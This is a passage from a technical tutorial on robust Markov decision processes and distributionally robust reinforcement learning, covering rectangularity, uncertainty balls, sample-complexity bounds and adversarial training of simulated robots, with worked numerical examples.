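An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but under state rectangularity the agent may need to randomise. The robust Bellman equation then has a maximum over φ, the probabilities with which the agent takes each action:

V(s) = max over φ of min over P in U(s) of Σ φ(a) [r(s, a) + γ E_P(s,a) V(s′)].

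Grand-Clément proves that a stationary policy is still optimal if the uncertainty set is closed and convex as well as state-rectangular. If k numbers are enough to describe the uncertainty in a state, the agent never needs to mix more than k + 1 actions there. In the doors example, the only uncertain number is p, and the agent mixes two actions.

### The game against nature

Researchers often describe robust planning as a game between the agent and an imaginary opponent called nature. The agent chooses a policy, and nature then chooses the model in U that gives that policy the lowest value. Under either kind of rectangularity, nature's problem is also an MDP. It has the same states, its actions are the possible next-state distributions, and its rewards are the agent's rewards with the sign reversed. Standard MDP algorithms can therefore find the worst case for a given policy.

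The two kinds of rectangularity differ in what nature's choice of model can depend on. Under state-action rectangularity, it can in effect depend on the action the agent has chosen, so randomising cannot help the agent. Under state rectangularity, it can depend on how likely the agent is to take each action, but not on which one the agent takes.

If the set is closed, convex and state-rectangular, the order of play does not matter:

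max over π of min over P of R(π, P) = min over P of max over π of R(π, P).

Grand-Clément shows that this is equivalent to a policy π\* and a model P\* being best responses to each other. A robust policy is therefore also optimal for a single ordinary model, P\*. In the tiger problem, P\* has an extinction risk of 20% without the programme.

Finding P\* and then planning with it in the ordinary way does not always work. For the doors, P\* has p = 0.5, and every policy is equally good under that model. This includes always going left, which guarantees nothing when p may be 0.

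### Does nature choose once or every time?

So far, nature has chosen one model and kept it. Suppose the same door has the reward on every visit, so p is always 0 or always 1. The agent can pick a door at random on the first visit, then stay with it if it found the reward and switch if it did not. From the second visit on, it always picks the right door. This policy has a value of 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.81/0.19) = 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best policy without memory.

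The result on stationary policies does not apply here because a set containing only p = 0 and p = 1 is not convex. If p could be any number from 0 to 1, nature could fix it at 0.5, and the agent would have nothing useful to learn. Memory would not help either if nature could pick a new good door before every visit.

| What the agent knows about the doors | Best guaranteed value |
|---|---|
| Either door could be bad, whatever the other is like | 0 |
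| One door is good on each visit, but it may change | 2.37 |
| The left door is good with a fixed probability between 0 and 1, and otherwise the right door is | 2.37 |
| The same door is good on every visit | 4.29 |

Wang and colleagues studied 36 versions of the game. They varied the kind of rectangularity, whether the set is convex, and whether the agent can randomise. They also varied whether the agent and nature could each use the full history, only the current state and time, or only the current state. The robust Bellman equation gives the correct value in 31 versions. In the other five, the agent can use more information than nature, and they link the failures to the agent's ability to learn how nature behaves. For cases where nature never changes its model, they propose a learning policy that becomes optimal as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) grows.

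None of the five failures occurs under state-action rectangularity. The tiger calculation therefore holds whether the extinction risk is constant or varies between 8% and 20% from year to year.

In other problems, the designer has to decide which kind of nature fits the application. Wang and colleagues suggest a fixed nature if the real environment is an MDP with the same states as the simulator but different probabilities. If the environment has hidden variables, its behaviour will appear to depend on the past, so they recommend a nature that can use the full history.

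The delivery robot had this problem when its model had no state for "out of order". If the robot assumes that p can take any value from 0 to 1 at each wait, it takes the ramp. It does only about 0.05 worse than the best plan, even though its model still doesn't include lift failures.

### When errors in different states are linked

Errors in different states often have a common cause, which makes the set of possible models non-rectangular. In a medical example from *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026), the same genetic and physiological factors influence how a patient moves between many states of health. Estimating all the transition probabilities together also produces a non-rectangular set, a joint confidence region in which a large error in one probability leaves less room for errors in the others.

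A designer can always enlarge such a set until it is rectangular, but this makes the agent more pessimistic. Suppose a drone has to fly east and then back west in a steady wind of unknown direction. The eastward flight succeeds with probability p and the westward flight with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.3 and 0.7. The chance that both succeed is p(1 − p), which is never below 0.21. A rectangular set also allows the wind to change direction and oppose both flights, so the worst-case chance drops to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A drone planning with that set would choose an alternative with a 15% chance of success over a round trip with at least a 21% chance.

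The robust Bellman equation gives 0.09 even if the designer starts from the original set, because it takes the worst case in each state separately. Grand-Clément proves that, for a closed convex set, the equation gives the right value for every choice of rewards, starting point and discount factor only if the set is state-rectangular. Several non-rectangular sets are still manageable if rewards do not depend on the next state.

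Links between states can also make the best policy depend on where the agent might have started. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent that is certain to start in the first of two states should always take the safe action there. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should toss a coin between the safe action and a risky one when it is in the first. The same unknown probability affects both states, and the value that does the most harm in the second makes the risky action turn out well in the first, so the agent can use the risky action as a hedge.

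Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be hard. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from work by Goh and coauthors, can be illustrated with a traveller who earns 1 on each visit to a home town. Nature sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1. The worst case is the choice of probabilities that keeps the traveller away from home for as long as possible.

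With n towns, this constraint means that the traveller returns after at most n steps on average. The expected reward is therefore at least 1/(1 − γ^n), and it can be that low only if some round trip visits every town exactly once. Computing the worst case would therefore determine whether such a trip exists. That problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time (a time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size). If nature could choose the roads from each town independently, its problem would be an ordinary MDP and much easier.

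### How much computation does robust planning need?

Linear programming solves an ordinary MDP in polynomial time. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies robust MDPs whose uncertainty sets are polytopes, which are defined by linear inequalities such as upper and lower limits on each probability. Earlier exact results assumed that the designer lists the corners of the set instead, but that list can be much longer. A cube in 30 dimensions needs only 60 inequalities but has about a billion corners.

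Pérez asks how hard it is to decide whether some policy has a worst-case value of at least a given threshold. With state-action rectangularity, the problem is in NP, so a computer can check a proposed solution, here a deterministic policy, in polynomial time. The policy's worst-case value has to satisfy an inequality for each of the infinitely many distributions in the set, but linear programming duality replaces these with a small number of inequalities.

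With state rectangularity, the best policy may be randomised, and its probabilities can be irrational, meaning that no fraction equals them. Grand-Clément describes a problem with two states, two actions, whole-number inputs and γ = 0.5, in which the agent should take one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. The method of proposing a policy and checking it therefore does not apply directly. Pérez instead writes the problem as a statement about real numbers, which shows that a computer can solve it with polynomial memory, though perhaps not in polynomial time.

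Pérez also shows that, even under state-action rectangularity, robust planning is at least as hard as solving parity games, which are two-player graph games used to verify software. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for parity games, and a polynomial-time algorithm for the robust threshold problem would provide one.

Pérez proves, however, that robust policy iteration takes polynomial time for polytopic sets with state-action rectangularity if the discount factor is fixed in advance. The algorithm computes the worst-case value of a policy, looks for actions that would improve it, and repeats. In the tiger problem, it might begin with doing nothing, which has a worst-case loss of 6.43. Managing for one year and then doing nothing would reduce the loss to 6.33, so the algorithm switches to managing every year, which has a loss of 5.78. Doing nothing for a year first would raise that loss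 to 5.96, so the algorithm stops. The bound on the number of rounds grows slightly faster than 1/(1 − γ), so the guarantee is weaker for agents that plan far ahead.

### Robust planning for the long-run average

Operators of systems that run indefinitely, such as a warehouse or a call centre, may care about the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. For this criterion, Wang and Si show that an agent can plan against a non-rectangular set of models without a robust Bellman equation. They assume that the same model from the set applies at every step.

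Their argument uses regret against the best long-run average reward for the true model. Suppose a learning algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, at a rate that holds for every model in the set. Its regret per step then shrinks to zero, so in the long run it earns as much per step as an agent that knew the model from the start. The most that nature can do is choose the model with the lowest achievable average:

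robust value = min over P in U of the best long-run average reward under P.

If the same door is good on every visit, an agent can learn which one it is and then earn a reward every second step, for an average of 0.5. The best policy without memory tosses a coin each time and averages 0.25. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (Wang and Si, 2025) gives a test for when memory is needed under state rectangularity. If nature keeps to one model and neither side can permanently cut off part of the state space, a stationary policy is optimal only if swapping the maximum and minimum in the average-reward Bellman equation leaves the average unchanged. For the doors, the swap raises the average from 0.25 to 0.5.

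The result for non-rectangular sets requires an algorithm that can learn every model in the set. Such algorithms exist if each model is weakly communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that it will eventually leave for good whatever it does. This rules out avoidable traps, which are actions whose bad consequences can never be undone. Suppose one door leads to a reward on every later step and the other to nothing forever, and two models differ only in which door is which. By the time the agent finds out, it can no longer switch, so any policy loses a fixed amount per step under at least one of the two models.

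The long-run average is also too coarse for some decisions. In the tiger problem, the extinction risk is at least 6% every year, so the tigers will eventually die out under any policy. Every policy therefore has an average loss of 1, and the criterion gives no reason to protect them.

Standard learning algorithms never stop exploring, so even as their average reward approaches the robust value, their total reward can fall further and further behind what they would have earned by receiving that value at every step. The 2026 paper's algorithm divides time into stages of increasing length. In each stage, the agent starts with the best stationary policy for a worst-case model and continually tests whether the data fit that model. If they don't, it switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the stage. The test becomes stricter over time, so false alarms become rarer. Wang and Si prove that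 the expected total shortfall then stays below a fixed limit, however long the agent runs.

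## How is the set of models chosen, and how much data does it take?

A designer who has one nominal model, and expects the real environment to differ from it somewhat, can plan against every model within a stated distance. Researchers call this distributionally robust reinforcement learning. For each state and action, the uncertainty set is a ball of radius δ around the nominal distribution P:

U(s, a) = every next-state distribution Q with D(Q, P) ≤ δ.

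D measures how far Q is from P. Each state-action pair has its own ball, so the set is state-action rectangular and the agent can use the robust Bellman equation. The designer's choice of D and δ affects both which errors the agent guards against and how much data it needs.

### Four kinds of ball

Suppose that under the nominal model, an action leads to a good state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a bad state worth 0 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is 9.

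The total-variation distance, familiar from the simulation lemma, is the share of the probability that has to move to turn P into Q, or half the sum of |Q(s′) − P(s′)| over all next states. With a radius of 0.1, nature moves 0.1 from the good state to the bad one, and the value falls from 9 to 0.8 × 10 = 8. In general, nature takes probability from the most valuable next states first and gives it all to the least valuable state. Chen and colleagues give an equivalent formula that needs a search over only one number, α:

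worst case = max over α of { E_P[min(V, α)] − δ(α − min V) }.

Any state worth more than the best α loses all its probability. In the example, the best α is 10, which gives 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

The chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative changes in probability:

D(Q, P) = Σ P(s′) (1 − Q(s′)/P(s′))².

Moving 0.1 of probability from the good state to the bad state lowers the good state's probability by 11% and doubles the bad state's, so the divergence is 0.9 × 0.111² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.111. If the radius δ is not too large, the worst case is the mean minus √(δ × variance). The mean and variance here are both 9, so a radius of 0.111 again gives a worst case of 9 − √(0.111 × 9) = 8.

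A KL ball limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the alternative distribution as the first argument. Moving 0.1 of probability, so that (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.8, 0.2), gives a divergence of 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.044.

The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far the probability moves. In its simplest form, it is the smallest possible total of probability times distance. If the good and bad states are positions 5 metres apart, moving 0.1 from one to the other costs 0.5, so a radius of 0.5 gives a value of 8. There is a one-number formula here too:

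worst case = max over λ ≥ 0 of { E_P[min over y of (V(y) + λ d(x, y))] − λδ }.

Here x is the next state under the nominal model, y is the state nature moves the robot to instead, d is the distance between them and λ is the penalty per metre. At λ = 2, moving the robot from the good state to the bad one lowers the value by 10 but adds a penalty of 10. The formula then gives 9 − 2 × 0.5 = 8.

Wasserstein balls suit problems where nearby states are similar. Suppose the nominal model predicts that a robot will stop exactly 2 metres from an edge, and the robot actually stops at 1.99 metres. The Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions is 0.01, but the total-variation distance is 1, the largest possible, and the KL divergence is infinite.

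Adjusting a policy gradually is complicated because each change to the policy can also change the worst-case model. In *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026) derive the direction of improvement without differentiating the worst-case model. On small problems, their method found policies close to those from exact robust dynamic programming.

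### Which events does each ball include?

The four balls give the same result in the example, but they allow very different probabilities for rare events. The table uses the radii that lower the value from 9 to 8 and shows the highest probability nature can give to some other, disastrous event.

| Ball | Radius | Event with a nominal probability of one in a million | Event with a nominal probability of zero |
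|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| KL | 0.044 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Chi-squared | 0.111 | 0.03% | 0 |
| Wasserstein | 0.5 | 10% if it is 5 metres away, 1% if it is 50 metres away | The same |

Every distribution in a KL or chi-squared ball gives probability zero to any event that has probability zero under the nominal model, because otherwise the divergence would be infinite. Suppose a machine is worth 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it breaks down, and the nominal model gives a breakdown probability zero. The worst-case expected value over a KL ball is then 10, however large the radius. Over a total-variation ball of radius 0.1, which allows a breakdown probability of up to 0.1, it is 9.

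A nominal model may give an event zero probability only because the event has not happened yet. An event with a 5% chance per trial has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 trials. If it doesn't appear and the designer estimates the nominal model from those trials, a KL ball around that model excludes the event completely.

Total-variation balls do not always avoid this problem. Lu, Zhong and colleagues point out in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) that earlier work on learning with these balls used a definition that also rules out events with nominal probability zero. Their paper and the table both use the broader definition, which allows such events.

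A KL ball can still make the agent extremely pessimistic about events the nominal model allows. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) show in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* that the ball includes a model in which the worst next state the nominal model allows is certain, once the radius δ reaches ln(1/p), where p is the nominal model's smallest nonzero transition probability. In the example, p is 0.1, so this radius is 2.3. The agent then plans for that outcome at every step, but it still ignores anything the nominal model rules out.

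### KL balls, risk aversion and Hansen–Sargent control

The worst case over a KL ball also has a formula with a single unknown:

min over Q in the ball of E_Q[V] = sup over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ ln E_P[exp(−V/λ)] − λδ }.

To see where it comes from, replace the limit on divergence with a price. Nature can choose any distribution Q, but it pays λ for each unit of divergence, so it minimises

E_Q[V] + λ D(Q‖P).

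The solution multiplies each nominal probability by exp(−V/λ) and rescales them to sum to 1. This shifts probability towards states with low values. Substituting the solution back into the expression gives −λ ln E_P[exp(−V/λ)]. The final −λδ is there because λ multiplies the amount by which the divergence exceeds δ.

In the example, the best λ is 12.33. The probability of the good state is multiplied by 4/9 and becomes 0.4, while the bad state's stays at 0.1. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.8 and 0.2. The first term of the formula is 8.55 and the second is 0.55, so the worst case is 8.55 − 0.55 = 8.

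The first term can also be interpreted as risk aversion. An agent that fully trusts the nominal model but is averse to risk, with utility −exp(−V/λ), would be indifferent between the gamble and a certain 8.55. A risk-neutral agent that doubts its model, with a penalty of λ on divergence, gives the gamble the same value. We therefore can't tell from an agent's choices alone whether it is averse to risk or doubts its model. Planning with this exponential utility is called risk-sensitive control. When λ is large, the value is close to the mean minus variance/(2λ). As λ approaches zero, it approaches the value of the worst possible outcome.

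The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent used this connection to model people who make decisions using an economic model they do not fully trust. Their paper *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001) compares a version that limits divergence with one that penalizes it at a fixed rate. Lanzani's agent that doubts its models uses the same kind of penalty, but sets the rate according to how well its models have explained the past.

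A fixed limit on KL divergence and a fixed penalty λ per unit of divergence can give the same answer in one problem and different answers in another. Suppose the good state is worth 20 instead of 10. With a KL ball of radius 0.044, the best λ doubles and the worst-case probability of the bad state stays at 0.2. With λ fixed at 12.33, that probability rises to 0.36, because shifting probability to the bad state now lowers the expected value by more, while the penalty for doing so is unchanged. An agent with a fixed penalty therefore becomes more pessimistic as the stakes rise. Hansen and Sargent's limit also differs from a rectangular set of KL balls, because it applies to the total discounted divergence over the whole future, while each ball limits the divergence in a single step.

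For small balls, the worst case is approximately

E_P[V] − √(2δ × variance of V under P).

The approximation gives 8.11 in the example, compared with the exact value of 8. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses it to learn from one sample at a time. This is difficult with the exact formula, which takes the logarithm of an average, because a logarithm computed from one sample is biased. The algorithm instead keeps running averages of V and V², and uses them to calculate the mean and variance.

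Wang and Zhang's guarantee holds if γ(1 + √(2δ)) is below 1, where δ is the radius. At γ = 0.9, this means a radius below about 0.006. The approximation then changes the values by at most γδ/(1 − γ) times the gap between the highest and lowest values. With γ = 0.9 and a radius of 0.005, this bound is 4.5% of the gap.

### How large should the ball be?

If the nominal model comes from data, the ball can be a confidence region, which contains the true distribution with a stated probability. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, describe the standard construction. Suppose there are S states and A actions, and the dataset has n transitions from each pair of a state and an action. All the true distributions lie within their balls with probability at least 1 − η if the total-variation radius is

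½ √((2/n) ln(S × A × 2^S / η)).

For 20 states, 5 actions and 95% confidence, 100 transitions per state-action pair give a radius of 0.33. In the earlier example, a ball of this size would reduce the value from 9 to 5.7, even if the nominal model were exactly right. Reducing the radius to 0.1 takes about 1,070 transitions per pair, or 107,000 in total. With 40 states, the total rises to about 360,000.

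The designer needs some of this data because the guarantee has to cover many distributions at once. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) explain in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* that the designer has to divide the permitted chance of error among all the distributions. To be 95% confident in 100 balls together, the designer needs 99.95% confidence in each. The factor 2^S adds even more to the data requirement in this example, because the formula guards against errors in every possible direction.

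Petrik and Russell argue that confidence regions are larger than necessary for two reasons. A confidence region gives a valid lower bound for every possible assignment of values to the next states, but the agent needs the bound for only one. It also gives a valid bound for every policy at once, although the agent will use only one.

Suppose the designer is 95% sure that the probability of the bad state is at most 0.15. The designer can then be 95% sure that the value is at least 8.5. Any set that includes a distribution with a value of 8.5 or less gives a safe estimate, even if it leaves out the true distribution, because the worst case over the set is then at most 8.5.

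The set must be safe for the values of the next states, but those values depend on the robust policy, which depends on the set. Petrik and Russell's algorithm starts with a guess at the values, builds a small set that is safe for them and solves the robust MDP. If the set is not safe for the resulting values, the algorithm adds them to its list and builds a new set that is safe for the whole list. It may never stop by itself, in which case the designer can fall back on a Bayesian version of a confidence region. The method also requires a prior over transition probabilities, and its guarantee depends on that prior.

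In one experiment, an action led to one of five states with fixed values from 1 to 5. Petrik and Russell generated 200 datasets of each size and calculated a lower bound on the value with each method. At 95% confidence, a bound should be too high about 5% of the time. The new method's bounds were too high about that often. The bounds from confidence regions were never too high, so those regions were too large. In two full MDPs, however, none of the robust methods gave a bound that was too high, so even the new method's smaller sets were larger than necessary.

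Knowing a system's structure can reduce the amount of data needed much further. A network of ten computers, each either working or not, has 1,024 states. If a computer's chance of failing depends only on its own state and those of two neighbours, there are eight cases to learn for each computer, or 80 in all for a given action. Schnitzer and colleagues build a set of models for each part of the system and combine them. The exact combination is hard to plan with because it is usually not convex, so they replace it with a slightly larger set that linear programming can handle. Enlarging the set can only lower the guaranteed value, so the guarantee still holds. In their experiments, this reduced the number of samples needed by orders of magnitude.

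### What the learning guarantees assume

Confidence regions shrink as data accumulate because they cover only sampling error, but a ball that has to cover the gap between a simulator and the real world should not. Theorists usually assume the designer has fixed the ball's radius in advance, and ask how much data the agent needs to learn the best robust policy for that radius.

These results assume that the data come from the centre of the ball, and they guarantee performance in the real environment only if it lies inside the ball. Suppose the designer sets a radius of 0.1 around the delivery robot's simulated lift probability of 0.5. The worst case is then 0.4, where waiting is worth 0.87, which still beats the ramp, so the robot waits. If the real probability is 0.2, waiting is worth only 0.714. The robot would take the ramp only if the radius were more than about 0.2.

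The assumption about the centre can fail too. If the designer pools equal numbers of records from a building where the probability is 0.5 and one where it is 0.2, the estimate approaches 0.35. A ball of radius 0.1 around 0.35 contains neither building's probability. An agent that learns directly from a world outside its set needs a different kind of guarantee.

### Learning from a simulator

The easiest way to learn is from a simulator that lets the agent start in any state and try any action. The agent draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, estimates the nominal distributions from the observed frequencies, and runs robust value iteration with a ball around each estimate. The sample complexity is the number of samples the agent needs for its policy's worst-case value to be within ε of the best possible.

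Ordinary reinforcement learning needs about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. One might expect robustness to cost extra. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it depends on the ball. With total variation, the requirement is

SA / ((1 − γ)² × max(1 − γ, δ) × ε²),

which is never more than the ordinary requirement. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, it is ten times smaller.

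The saving comes from the way total variation limits the differences between states. At every step, nature can send the agent to the worst state with probability δ. Let G be the gap between the highest and lowest robust values. One step adds at most 1 to the gap, and only a share 1 − δ of the later gap remains, so

G ≤ 1 + γ(1 − δ)G.

G is therefore at most 1/δ. With δ = 0.1, the robust values differ by at most 10, while in an ordinary MDP with γ = 0.99, values can differ by up to 100. Values in a smaller range are easier to estimate. The agent needs less data because the robust objective gives little weight to anything more than about ten steps ahead. This short horizon is a disadvantage if the nominal model is right and the task is long.

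With a chi-squared ball, the agent never needs less data than in ordinary reinforcement learning, and often needs far more. According to the latest bounds, from Chen and colleagues, it needs at least 1 + δ/(1 − γ) times as much and at most 1 + max(√δ, δ)/(1 − γ) times as much, where δ is the ball's radius and γ is the discount factor. The two bounds are equal when δ is 1 or more. At δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent needs about 100 times as much data.

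Chen and colleagues explain that the shape of a chi-squared ball depends strongly on its centre, so a small error in the nominal model can have a large effect on the worst case. Suppose the bad state has a true probability of 0.0001 but never appears in the data, so its estimated probability is zero. The nominal value and the worst case over a total-variation ball each change by only 0.001. The worst case over a chi-squared ball of radius 0.111 changes by 0.034, because the estimated variance falls to zero and the allowance for error falls to zero with it.

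The effect is even larger for a KL ball of radius 0.044. Nature can raise a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.012, so overlooking the event changes the worst case by 0.12. This is one reason the bounds for KL balls depend on the smallest nonzero transition probability, p.

Early bounds for KL balls grew exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). The best upper bound before November 2026 was proportional to 1/(p(1 − γ)⁴ε²), even for a tiny ball that should hardly differ from an ordinary MDP. Wang, Bastian and colleagues removed this anomaly. For a radius below 1, their upper bound multiplies the ordinary requirement by about

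min{ exp(2δ/p), 1 + 2√δ/p, 2/p } + √δ/(1 − γ).

If δ is less than both p and (1 − γ)², this is no more than a constant, so a very small amount of robustness is almost free. For larger balls, they prove that every algorithm needs at least the ordinary requirement multiplied by

max{ 1, δe^δ/(1 − γ), δ²(1 − γ)/p }.

This lower bound holds for radii from 1 − γ up to ln(1/p).

The next table evaluates the bounds at γ = 0.99 for the radii from the earlier example. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful. Where there are two figures, the first is a proven lower bound on the data needed, and the second is an amount that is enough.

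| Ball | Radius | Smallest transition probability | Samples, as a multiple of the ordinary requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | Any | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared | 0.111 | Any | 12 to 34 |
| KL | 0.044 | 0.1 | 5 to 24 |
| KL | 0.044 | 0.001 | 5 to 440 |
| KL | 0.044 | 0.000001 | 20 to 420,000 |

When rare transitions are possible, there is still a wide gap between the number of samples proven necessary and the number proven sufficient. The gap closes once the radius reaches ln(1/p), where the agent needs about SA/p samples whatever the value of ε. At that radius, the agent plans for the worst next state that the nominal model allows, so it only has to see each possible transition once and does not need to estimate its probability.

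### Learning from a fixed dataset

In medicine and other fields where experiments are costly or dangerous, the agent may have only a record of past decisions, with no way to collect more data on rarely chosen actions. Shi and colleagues extend their results to datasets that include every pair of a state and an action. In the bounds, 1/m replaces SA, the number of pairs, where m is the share of the data that comes from the rarest pair. If there are 100 pairs and they appear equally often, 1/m is 100 and the bounds don't change. If the rarest pair makes up only 0.01% of the data, 1/m is 10,000 and the agent needs 100 times as many records.

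Real records often leave out some actions completely. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022) deals with such datasets for KL balls. Its algorithm takes the worst case over the ball to allow for differences between the nominal and real environments, then subtracts a penalty that depends on the data to allow for errors in estimating the nominal one. Shi and Chi prove that the algorithm is nearly optimal if the dataset meets a condition on how its distribution differs from the one the agent will face. This condition does not require data on every state and action.

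### Learning through live interaction

An agent that learns by trial and error in a training environment sees only the states it can reach there. Lu and colleagues prove that this can make robust learning impossible, even in problems that are easy with a simulator.

Their example has a good state with a reward of 1 per step and a bad state with no reward. Each episode begins in the good state and lasts three steps. In training, the agent never leaves the good state. From the bad state, one of the two actions is more likely to bring it back, but the agent does not know which one. The uncertainty set is a total-variation ball of radius δ, so in the worst case the agent moves to the bad state with probability δ at each step.

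Suppose δ is 0.1 and the two actions lead back to the good state with nominal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. If the agent plans to take the wrong action, its worst-case value is lower by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.06. It cannot learn which action is right from any number of training episodes. The best it can do is choose between the two actions with equal probability, which falls short of the best robust policy by 0.03 per episode. Its regret against that policy grows linearly, reaching 30 after 1,000 episodes. With a simulator, the agent could start in the bad state and try both actions.

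The problem remains if the training environment occasionally leads to the bad state, but so rarely that the agent would need an astronomical number of episodes to learn about it. Dong and coauthors (2022) claimed to have an algorithm whose regret grows slowly in environments where any action can lead to any state, but Lu and colleagues found an error in the proof.

Learning becomes possible again if some state has a worst-case value of zero whatever the agent does. An example is a state of permanent failure, such as a robot that has broken beyond repair. Nature then does best to move probability to that state, and the agent already knows its value. For a total-variation ball of radius δ, the worst case becomes

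(1 − δ) × the lowest expected value when no nominal probability may grow by a factor of more than 1/(1 − δ).

In the example with values of 10 and 0, the probability of the bad state can rise from 0.1 to 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. The expected value is then 8.89, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives 8, as before. This calculation uses only states that can occur in training.

Lu and colleagues' algorithm is optimistic about transitions in the training environment that it has not yet measured well, which encourages exploration, and pessimistic about how the real environment might differ. It needs about min(H, 1/δ) × H²SA/ε² episodes of H steps each. They apply it to a warehouse deciding how much stock to order when future demand may differ from past demand. The condition holds in their model because the warehouse enters a permanent emergency state if its backlog of orders becomes too large.

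The condition also means that the worst case involves permanent failure, so the agent has no incentive to learn how to recover from less serious problems that never occur in training.

Another way to make live learning possible is to exclude states that the agent cannot reach in training. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) does this for several agents that learn at the same time, since the agents cannot observe such states however long they interact. KL and chi-squared balls exclude such states automatically. In Lu and colleagues' example, a KL ball of any radius around the nominal model of the good state contains only that model. This eliminates the regret but also removes any protection against the bad state.

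## Does worst-case training make neural-network agents robust?

Robust value iteration finds a worst case for every state and action, so it needs a list of all states and actions. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so no computer can list every combination. Designers of such agents usually represent policies and values with neural networks and approximate the worst case during training. Training against this approximate worst case often makes an agent more reliable under disturbances like those it trained with. The benefit can shrink quickly outside that range, and a newly trained opponent may still defeat the agent.

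### An adversary that applies forces

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed an idea from robust control: an error in the model acts like an unexpected force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot feels an extra force against its feet. Their method, known as RARL, adds a second neural network called the adversary. It pushes the robot at points the designer has chosen, and its reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed. Training alternates between two steps:

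1. Hold the adversary fixed, run the robot in the simulator while the adversary pushes it, and adjust the robot's policy to raise its reward.
2. Hold the robot's policy fixed, run the simulator again, and adjust the adversary to lower the robot's reward.

The adversary corresponds to nature in a robust MDP, and the limit on its force corresponds to the radius of the uncertainty set. When the limit is zero, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

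The adversary can find pushes that a designer might overlook. In one task, the robot is a cart that balances a pole. When the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel. The cart then has to speed up to save the pole, and may run off the end of its track.

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated tasks. With no disturbance, the best RARL policy for a two-legged walker scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for ordinary training. On a one-legged hopper, the two methods scored about the same (3,590 and 3,614). When the researchers changed the mass and friction of the hopper and a two-legged "half-cheetah" after training, the RARL policies earned more reward than the ordinary ones for most combinations.

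### Why one adversary is not enough

A policy can do well against the adversary it trained with and still be fragile. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), Vinitsky, Du and colleagues trained several pairs of agents and adversaries from different random starting points, then swapped the adversaries. The agents did much worse against the other adversaries than against their own, even though all the adversaries had the same strength limit.

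An example adapted from theirs, with invented rewards, shows why. A robot walks east in a strong wind that may come from the north or the south.

| Robot's policy | Reward in a north wind | Reward in a south wind | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Walk slowly and upright | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The maximin policy is to walk slowly, but alternating training does not find it. While the adversary sends a north wind, the robot earns the most by leaning north. The adversary then switches to a south wind, the robot learns to lean south, and the cycle repeats. Whenever training stops, a change of wind can reduce the robot's reward to 0. If the robot instead meets both winds equally often, leaning either way earns 5 on average and walking slowly earns 6, so it learns to walk slowly.

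Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train the robot against a population of adversaries. The program picks one at random at the start of each episode. The robot learns from every episode, but each adversary learns only from the episodes it is picked for. If the robot adapts too closely to one adversary, another can exploit this.

In the experiments, the adversaries added disturbances of up to a quarter of the robot's own range to its motor commands. The table gives the average reward, over ten training runs, in eight simulators with unfamiliar friction patterns.

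| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Four-legged "ant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Randomised simulator | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

On the hopper, results began to decline when the population grew beyond about three adversaries. The total amount of experience was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population had less to learn from. This may explain the decline, but the researchers did not establish that it was the cause.

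*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) proposes updating only the few adversaries that currently do the most damage. Updating all of them gave poor results, even against the worst adversary in the agent's own training group. The paper also uses a stricter test, which freezes the finished policy and trains a new adversary against it, with ten random seeds. Policies trained with a single adversary performed fairly well under random noise in their actions, but the herding method did better against the new adversaries.

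### Randomised simulators

The last row of the table comes from domain randomisation. The designer chooses a range for each uncertain quantity, such as mass or friction. The program draws new values from these ranges at the start of every episode, and the agent learns to maximise its average reward across them. This requires no adversary, but an agent with a good average can still perform poorly in some conditions, and training may not find a good average.

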